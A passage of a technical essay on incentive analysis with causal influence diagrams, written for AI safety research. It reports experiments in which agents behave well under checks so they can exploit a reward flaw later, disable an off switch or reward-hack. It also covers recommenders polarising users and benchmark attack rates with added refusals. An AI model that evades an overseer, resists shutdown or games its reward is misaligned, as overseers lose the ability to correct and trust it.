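For example, the lecturer had no ICI on student illness because putting a lecture online did not affect who was ill. But if crowded lecture rooms spread colds that keep students away from later lectures, the graph needs an arrow from the decision to illness, and an ICI becomes possible. The order of events rules out some arrows, such as one from the recommender's posts to a user's original opinions.

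If a cautious modeller drew every arrow that the order of events allows, every variable between the decision and the utility would meet the criterion, and the analysis would rule out only what timing had already ruled out. The useful results come from the arrows the modeller leaves out, each of which is a claim that an effect does not exist. An experiment can show that an effect exists, but one that finds no effect may have missed a small one.

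Fortunately, a small enough effect can hide only a small incentive. U_{X_d} can differ from U only when X_d differs from X, so

|E[U_{X_d}] − E[U]| ≤ P(X_d ≠ X) × (highest utility − lowest utility),

with all quantities taken within one decision context. Suppose utility is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and that switching to the other kind of post would change the opinions of at most 1% of users. The two expectations then differ by at most 0.01 clicks per post.

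This bound depends on how many individuals change, which may not be visible in average opinion if opposite changes cancel out. The bound must also cover every decision available to the agent. Data on ordinary posts may be of little help in judging the posts that a recommender would find by searching for whatever gets the most clicks.

### Leaving out and merging variables

The criterion gives no result for a variable that is not in the graph. Suppose late-night posts make users lose sleep, and tired users click more. If the diagram has no node for sleep, this effect is part of the direct arrow from posts to clicks. The diagram may be correct about the variables it includes, but a designer who checks its nodes one by one will never consider sleep.

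A modeller who leaves out an intermediate variable has to add an arrow from its cause to its effect. If posts persuade a user's friends, who then persuade the user, a diagram without the friends still needs an arrow from posts to the user's opinions. A modeller who thinks only about what the user reads could easily forget that arrow.

When a modeller merges two variables, the new node inherits the arrows of both. It therefore meets the criterion if either variable did, and sometimes when neither did, as in the earlier example of users' musical taste and politics. Merging cannot hide an incentive if the modeller keeps all the arrows, but keeping them sometimes creates a cycle, as it does when original and influenced opinions are merged. If the modeller avoids the cycle by dropping the arrow from posts to opinions, the criterion wrongly rules out an ICI on opinions.

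Some measured quantities combine the effects of different causes. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) considers an observed feature with two hidden causes, only one of which affects the outcome of interest. A test score, for example, can rise because a student has learned more or because somebody leaked the answers, and only learning makes the student better at a later job. If the graph has no node for learning, drawing an arrow from the score to job performance implies that leaked answers improve performance, while omitting the arrow leaves out the benefit of learning. The paper concludes that it is sometimes meaningless to ask whether such a feature is causal.

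Even when every arrow is correct, how reassuring the absence of an ICI is depends on the choice of variables. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an ICI means little in practice if one variable acts as a proxy for another. Suppose angry users click more, polarisation has no effect on clicks, and the posts that make people angry also polarise them. A recommender with an ICI on anger but not on polarisation would then choose much the same posts as one with an ICI on polarisation.

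### Independent noise and finitely many values

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) also requires independent noise, and leaving out a common cause violates this requirement. The proof that an ICI needs a path still holds, but the d-separation tests for other incentives can fail. Suppose a storm that is missing from Mr Jones's diagram both delays his newspaper and waters his lawn. A late newspaper is then evidence of rain even when he knows the forecast. The diagram wrongly implies that the newspaper has no value of information and that he has no reason to respond to it.

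Because every variable must have finitely many values, an optimal policy always exists. Without this requirement, an agent could, for example, choose any positive whole number D and receive utility 1 − 1/D. A larger number is always better, so no policy is optimal. An ICI requires a certain inequality to hold under every optimal policy. If there are none, that condition is trivially true, even for variables that the agent cannot affect. The definition would then need an extra condition, such as the existence of an optimal policy. The requirement excludes little in practice, since a computer program has only finitely many possible outputs of a given length.

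### Causal relations that change

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relations that change over time are hard to express in a causal diagram. A fixed graph needs an arrow wherever one variable could directly affect another, even if it usually does not. Suppose an assistant cannot edit a user's calendar until the user grants it access, which it can request. An analyst who draws only the effects that are possible on the first day will leave out the arrow from the assistant's commands to the calendar. The graph should include this arrow from the start, along with a node for access that determines whether the commands have any effect. It should also include arrows for any other effects the agent could make possible by its own actions, such as the sequences of moves in Super Mario that make the game run arbitrary code.

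The direction of influence can also depend on circumstances. For example, if two friends see the same post and the one who sees it first influences the other, the graph needs arrows both ways between their opinions, which creates a cycle. The modeller can avoid the cycle by giving each friend a separate node for each point in time, but this requires more arrows, which can produce more false alarms.

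Some situations have no fixed set of variables. Carey notes that a game tree, which branches at every choice or chance event, can contain different variables in different branches. If a variable does not exist in some branches, the probability that it takes a given value after an intervention may be undefined. For example, a user who deletes their account has no opinion of next week's posts. A modeller can add "no longer a user" as a possible value, but this becomes unwieldy if the branches have little in common. Carey suggests that researchers might develop graphical criteria for such trees.

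### Arrows that follow from the design

Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the causal relations because they built the agent and chose its objective. How far this helps depends on which missing arrows the conclusion relies on. Compare two arguments that a recommender has no ICI on political opinions:

- The recommender shows only posts about sport, and these do not affect anyone's politics.
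- The reward comes from a frozen click model whose only inputs are the post and a user profile saved before the session.

The first claim is about people and could be wrong. The designers can check the second, which is about software, by reading the code and the records of how they built the click model. If the second claim is true, there is no path from current opinions to the reward, even if the posts change those opinions. The designers only need to know that enough arrows are missing to cut every path through the variable, so they can be unsure about the rest of the graph.

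The second argument must stay true as long as the system runs. Retraining the click model on users whom earlier posts have influenced would restore the path. Adjusting the model whenever users complain would also restore it, because users' opinions affect what they complain about.

For many systems, this kind of cut is not available. When a chatbot's reward is people's ratings of its answers, the designers know that ratings enter the objective, but they cannot tell from the code whether an answer earns a high rating by informing the rater or by changing the rater's standards. Similarly, the designer of a trading program knows that its profit depends on the market price, but not how competitors' programs will react to its orders. Design choices determine what enters the objective directly, but not what influences those inputs through people or other companies' systems.

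### Can data replace causal knowledge?

Carey and colleagues claim that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions, and they cite a result that Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. That result is narrower than the claim, since it concerns only the incentives that a classifier creates for the people it classifies.

Suppose a company screens applicants for programming jobs partly by their contributions to open-source software, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people more skilled, the screening encourages *improvement*. If skilled people tend to contribute more but don't gain skill by doing so, it encourages *gaming*, since the extra contributions only raise an applicant's score. The same data on contributions and skill can fit either explanation.

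The theorem imagines a procedure that receives the joint distribution of the variables and the cost to people of changing each one. The procedure either returns a classifier that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose we know which variables have an arrow between them but not which way the arrows point. To find the direction of the arrow between A and B, we can

1. treat B as the outcome to improve;
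2. set the costs so that people can change A for free but cannot afford to change anything else;
3. run the procedure.

If the arrow runs from A to B, some change to A improves B, so the procedure returns a classifier. If the arrow runs from B to A, changing A cannot affect B, because a path from A to B would complete a cycle. The procedure therefore reports that no classifier exists. Running the procedure once for each arrow gives the direction of every arrow. Observational data cannot in general determine these directions, so a procedure that always worked would have to use causal knowledge.

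The proof assumes that for every arrow from A to B, some change to A raises the average of B. This holds for a broad class of models, but not all. For example, if B is A multiplied by independent noise with an average of zero, A affects B but the average of B is zero whatever A is. Miller and colleagues also point out that their theorems are not hardness results in themselves. Experiments can still reveal the direction of an arrow.

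Knowing the graph is not always enough to distinguish improvement from gaming. In one example, a classifier that scores people only on an effect of skill still encourages improvement if changing that effect is easier for people who also change a cause of skill, even though scoring only an effect seems to invite gaming.

In their blog post, Everitt and colleagues say that a full incentive analysis strictly requires a causal model, but they leave extending Miller and colleagues' result to other types of incentive for future work. For the ICI, the earlier pair of models, in which utility copies either X or the decision, already provides a direct argument for this requirement. There is an ICI on X only if utility copies X. Data on the agent's decisions and their results cannot distinguish the two models, but an experiment that sets X directly can.

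### Diagrams drawn by language models

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model draws the diagram before it acts. The model receives a task and a list of available actions, then calls functions built on the *PyCID* library to add nodes and arrows. The program converts the finished diagram into text and puts it at the start of the prompt. The model must identify where it is in the diagram and consider how to act more safely and helpfully. After each step, it can revise the diagram based on what it has observed.

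The researchers tested causal influence prompting (CIP) with four models from 2024. One benchmark, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which running code could do harm. The table compares CIP with an existing prompt that tells the agent to watch for risks. An attack succeeds if the agent runs the harmful code and the code has its intended effect.

| Model | Refusals, existing prompt | Refusals, CIP | Successful attacks, existing prompt | Successful attacks, CIP |
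|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 47% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22% | 35% | 60% | 52% |

Even with the new method, attacks succeeded in at least a third of cases. On MobileSafetyBench, where agents operate a simulated phone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of the high-risk tasks with CIP. But GPT-4o and Claude lost up to 14% of their success rate on low-risk tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading text messages. The gains over existing safety prompts were smaller on AgentHarm, a third benchmark, which contains openly harmful requests.

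A verification function checks each diagram for cycles, disconnected parts and other structural faults, but not whether its arrows are correct. For example, a diagram could omit the arrow from sending a message to revealing a password and still pass. The benchmark results do not show that the diagrams were correct either, since a prompt that makes a model think about consequences might help even if some arrows are wrong. The agents used their diagrams to guide their actions and did not need the path criterion for that. Wrongly finding no path would matter much more to a designer who relied on that finding to rule out an incentive.

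### Deriving utilities from causal structure

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, addresses how to decide which variables the utility should depend on. He defines the value of x given y as the value that x adds once y is in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Vassend proposes the rule that once we know a variable's direct effects, its additional value should not depend on any other variable except its causes. For example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, which a risk factor makes more likely. Once we know whether the symptoms improved and whether there was a reaction, the risk factor should make no further difference to the value of giving the drug. Vassend uses the rule in an algorithm that constructs influence diagrams automatically.

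The rule takes the causal graph as given and requires it to include every shared effect of any two variables. For example, someone may value orange juice and a medicine independently because they do not know that the combination causes a nasty side effect. If the graph omits the side effect, their mistaken valuation will still satisfy the rule. Vassend calls the completeness requirement a tentative modelling assumption that depends on empirical facts. One advantage of his approach is that correcting the graph requires changing only the affected parts of the utility function. But the rule concerns how a rational agent should value things, so an analyst cannot use it to find out which variables enter an existing AI system's reward.

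### Learning the graph from the agent or from experiments

Designers might also get the diagram from the AI system itself. Carey discusses a 2024 theorem by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. He doubts that this will give designers usable diagrams soon. Real systems do not adapt well to every change, and whatever causal knowledge they have may be spread over millions of internal parameters. He suggests testing whether leading systems have causal models and looking for ways to extract them. The theorem does not imply that an agent can answer the nested counterfactual questions in the definition of an ICI.

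Experiments can test the arrows, as in the procedure for finding decision nodes by intervention, but only if the experimenter can change the relevant variables. Carey suggests combining experimental data with what the modeller already knows. He adds that a designer with abundant experimental data might be able to calculate some safety and fairness properties directly, without a graphical criterion.

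## Whether the system pursues the utility in the graph

The definition of an instrumental control incentive (ICI) concerns the optimal policies for the utility in the diagram. A real system may follow none of them because it is too weak to find the path that an optimal policy uses, because it has false beliefs about what affects what, or because training gave it a goal other than the reward that the modeller drew as the utility node. Any of these gaps can cause a false alarm, where there is an ICI on X but the system does not use X, or a missed incentive, where the system uses X although there is no ICI on it.

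A designer may rely on a missing path in the graph to rule out an instrumental control incentive. This conclusion holds even if the system is too weak to find an optimal policy, because the soundness proof covers bad policies as well as optimal ones. It can fail if the system has false beliefs or has learned a different goal, because the system's own model of the world may contain a path that the graph lacks, or a path may lead to the system's own goal instead of the reward.

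### Systems too weak to find the path

A weak system mostly causes false alarms, in which the graph shows an incentive that the system doesn't act on. Only experiments can show whether a system finds a path to its score, and the MONA experiments of 2025 had mixed results. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in the test-writing task, but not the expected collusion in the auction environment. The auction agents may have failed to discover collusion, or collusion may have earned less reward than the researchers thought. If the agents were too weak to discover it, a stronger system with the same reward might still learn to collude.

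Weakness can also lead the analyst to miss an incentive if they rely on a particular model and not just on the graph. Take the recommender that can show quizzes as well as provocative and apolitical posts. If quizzes earn 0.51 clicks whatever users' opinions are, and provocative posts earn 0.50, showing quizzes is the only optimal policy and there is no ICI on opinion. But a recommender that never tries quizzes will settle on provocative posts, which get half of their clicks through their effect on opinions. The graph still admits an ICI on opinion, so the path criterion would not have misled the analyst.

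### False beliefs about the graph

A system can correctly predict the results of its decisions and still be wrong about how those decisions cause them. Suppose provocative posts get 0.50 clicks and apolitical posts 0.35, regardless of users' opinions, and polarisation is only a by-product. A recommender that never observes opinions might attribute the whole difference to polarisation. Nothing it observes contradicts this, because its model predicts the right number of clicks for both kinds of post.

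The mistake matters when the recommender gains a new option, such as inviting users to political discussion groups. In the true graph, the groups change opinions but opinions do not affect clicks, so there is no ICI on opinion. The recommender still sends the invitations because it predicts that polarised users will click more. If it keeps learning, it will eventually correct this prediction, but only after it has polarised users. The opposite error occurs when opinions do affect clicks but the recommender treats them as a by-product. The ICI on opinion is then a false alarm, because the recommender will ignore the groups.

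### Learning algorithms that ignore part of the graph

A learning algorithm can have a similar blind spot without any explicit beliefs, because its update rule builds in assumptions about how actions lead to reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms in environments where something can replace the agent's chosen action with another. For example, an overseer might override a dangerous action, or damage might stop a robot's arm from following commands. The paper adds to the usual Markov decision process a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that an agent with policy π ends up taking action a in state s. Since the function depends on the whole policy, an overseer can override an action because of what the agent would do in another state.

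Three of the algorithms keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move Q(s, a) towards the reward they have just received plus the discounted value of an action in the next state. They differ in which next action they use:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
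- Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, after any override.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, keeps no such table. It tries variations of the policy and favours those that earn more total reward.

In the main experiment, an agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, an overseer checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If so, the overseer makes the agent abort, and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

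Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column gives the expected reward per episode, calculated from the rewards above.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
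| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |
| (Honest policy, for comparison) | reality | complete | complete | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy found the optimal policy, which behaves well in simulation to exploit the flaw in reality. There is an ICI on the overseer's intervention because this policy's expected reward would fall from 2.7 to −2.7 if the overseer intervened as it does against Q-learning. But the ICI is a false alarm for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which never learned to avoid the intervention. When the overseer makes the agent abort, these algorithms record the loss under "abort", the action the agent took, so the value of exploiting stays high.

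More training would not change this. Langlois and Everitt prove that if training keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct if nobody ever overrode the agent. Virtual Sarsa does the same if its policy comes to choose the highest-valued action. Empirical Sarsa takes later overrides into account but ignores any override of its current action. It therefore has an incentive to steer towards states with less oversight, but not to disguise its current action.

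This blindness is useful in some environments and harmful in others. In a second experiment, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In a third, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. (Some virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth in the off-switch task, which the paper puts down to unstable training.)

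The paper handles this by drawing the problem that the algorithm solves, which may differ from the actual environment. In the diagram for Q-learning, the agent's chosen action always takes effect, so no path runs through the override. This result holds only for interference that replaces actions. If the overseer instead changed the state of the environment, for example by locking a door, Q-learning would learn to plan around it. The experiments also used very small environments and did not cover the policy-gradient methods that companies commonly use to train language models.

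### What a capable agent must have learned

A designer might hope that false beliefs disappear as systems become more capable. Two theorems support this to some extent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that performs optimally under enough changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal graph. The theorem requires that

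- the diagram has one decision and one utility node, and includes all common causes;
- the agent does as well as possible after every *local* intervention, which changes a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions;
- the best policy depends on how the environment behaves;
- the decision affects no variable that in turn affects utility.

The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. The proof recovers the graph from the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a medical system might earn 1 for correctly predicting whether a patient will have a fever. Someone tells it that the patient received either a drug that prevents fever, with probability q, or an infection. If a fraction p of infected patients develop a fever, the system should predict fever as long as (1 − q)p is above one half. If it stops predicting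 fever at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8. A similar test gives the probability of fever without the infection, and if the two probabilities differ, infection affects fever.

One can reconstruct the causal graph of everything that affects utility, together with its probabilities, by asking enough such questions. The exceptions require finely tuned models, such as one in which a variable changes how widely utility varies but not its average. A slightly suboptimal agent still reveals an approximate model, though weak arrows may be missing. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall from optimal while that shortfall is small.

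The last condition on the list is a problem for incentive analysis because it excludes every graph that admits an ICI on a variable between the decision and the utility. It allows a system that labels images, but not a recommender whose posts affect clicks through opinions. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to the excluded graphs, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a follow-up cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), deals with this case.

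The other theorem allows actions to affect the environment but yields a different kind of model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment, such as reaching a sequence of states in a given order. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe. The environment's rules do not change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. For goals with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

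Let P be the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The theorem says that one can recover an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method asks the agent to achieve either of two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues, since a competent agent will tend to pick the goal it is more likely to reach. For a transition with probability P = 0.5, an optimal agent with goals of up to 51 steps gives an estimate of P with an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal one gives the same bound with goals of up to 101 steps. However, the agent may have learned little about very unlikely transitions, for which an error of this size can be larger than the probability.

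The authors tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error was low and shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But the authors also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, so it does not need a world model. The theorem covers only fully observed environments, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

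Transition probabilities do not always determine a causal graph. If the state includes a user's mood and opinion at the same moment, an agent can predict how each action changes both without knowing which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also stress that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

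Capability alone does not justify attributing the true graph to a system. The attribution is reasonable if the system copes with the changes that would expose a wrong graph. For the recommender, these include interventions that hold users' opinions fixed while it chooses posts. Even great success at getting clicks from ordinary users does not show that it would cope with such changes.

Richens and Everitt are optimistic about the practical use of their result because a sufficiently robust agent would contain the causal model that safety methods need. Carey doubts that designers will soon be able to extract such models. To use a path-specific objective, he says, the designer of a recommender needs either the system's own model of how it manipulates users or data on how preferences would develop naturally, which may be expensive to obtain. The strength of an incentive depends on nested counterfactuals,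 so he suggests either adding independence assumptions to measure it or finding definitions that are easier to test.

### Predicting a system from its behaviour

If designers cannot read a system's model directly, they might try to infer it from the system's behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much they could infer this way. They assume that the system maximises expected utility in its own causal model, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

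In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each leads to each combination of blood pressure and health. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The paper gives two causal models that agree on everything observed in training. The table shows the share of patients who end up healthy under each model.

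| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI will choose treatment 1 for the new patients if it has learned model A, and treatment 0 if it has learned model B. No amount of data from training can show which it will do.

Observed behaviour is sometimes enough to rule out some of a system's possible decisions. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can do this after an intervention that fixes some variables. It is generally easier if those variables often took the values fixed by the intervention during training, and if the system is also grounded in other environments where experimenters fixed some of them. But if the system learns that some part of the environment has changed and nobody specifies how, the observer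 cannot rule out any decision.

These limits are compatible with the world-model theorems. If an agent chose well after every possible intervention, its choices would reveal whether it had learned model A or B. But a grounded agent's choices show only that it understands its training environment.

The same gap applies to ICIs. Suppose X and U both copy D in training, and we want to know whether the agent believes that D affects U through X or directly. It chooses D = 1 in either case. We could test this by holding X at 0, telling the agent that we have done so, and penalizing D = 1 slightly. If the agent believes D affects U through X, it would switch to D = 0, because D = 1 would no longer bring it any utility. If it believes the effect is direct, it would keep choosing D = 1.

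### Learned goals and how to measure them

The analysis so far assumes that the system pursues the utility in the diagram. Training may instead produce a system with a different goal that also earned high reward in training, like reaching the end of the level instead of the coin in CoinRun. For example, a recommender's reward might be predicted clicks from a frozen model, so that no path to its reward runs through users' current opinions. If the posts with the most predicted clicks also get the most real clicks during training, a system that pursues real clicks earns just as much reward. Once it can increase real clicks by polarising users, it has a reason to do so, even though the graph of its reward rules out an ICI on opinions. Conversely, a system rewarded for real clicks may have learned only to match posts to users' stated interests, in which case the graph shows an ICI on opinions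 but the system does not try to influence them.

Bellot and colleagues also show how much a learned goal adds to an observer's uncertainty. In the medical example, behaviour alone shows that the AI expects treatment 1 to be at most 0.4 worse than treatment 0 for the new patients. If the AI has its own notion of health, under which at least 90% of officially healthy patients count as healthy, that limit rises to 0.64. If the two notions are unrelated, treatment 1 could be worse by the maximum of 1, so the observer has learned nothing.

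One can also test how well a proposed goal explains a system's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, for this purpose. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of expected utility that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents of varying competence that pursue the proposed goal and have no other preferences.
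2. Choose the policy among them that best predicts the system's actual decisions, measured by the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to them.
3. Subtract the same measure for a policy that chooses completely at random.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG with respect to cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

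Rescaling the utility function does not change a system's MEG. MEG is zero if the system chooses at random or if its decisions cannot affect the utility. The maximum possible MEG is higher in problems with more decisions or more options, because they offer more chances to see that the behaviour is not accidental. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by considering a family of utility functions. They suggest using this for a recommender that may be influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction.

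MEG can help check the assumption behind an ICI. If a system has a low MEG with respect to its stated reward, the policies that are optimal for that reward are a poor guide to what it will do. A high MEG is weaker evidence that the system pursues the reward, because other goals may explain the same behaviour equally well. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent has the same MEG for reaching the coin as for reaching the end. The basic version of MEG also doesn't distinguish seeking a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it.

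MEG also does not distinguish a means from a side effect. A recommender that always shows provocative posts instead of apolitical ones has the maximum MEG of 0.69 with respect to polarising its users, since no other policy would polarise as many. It gets this score if polarisation increases its clicks, and also if polarisation reduces its clicks and it shows provocative posts only because people like them.
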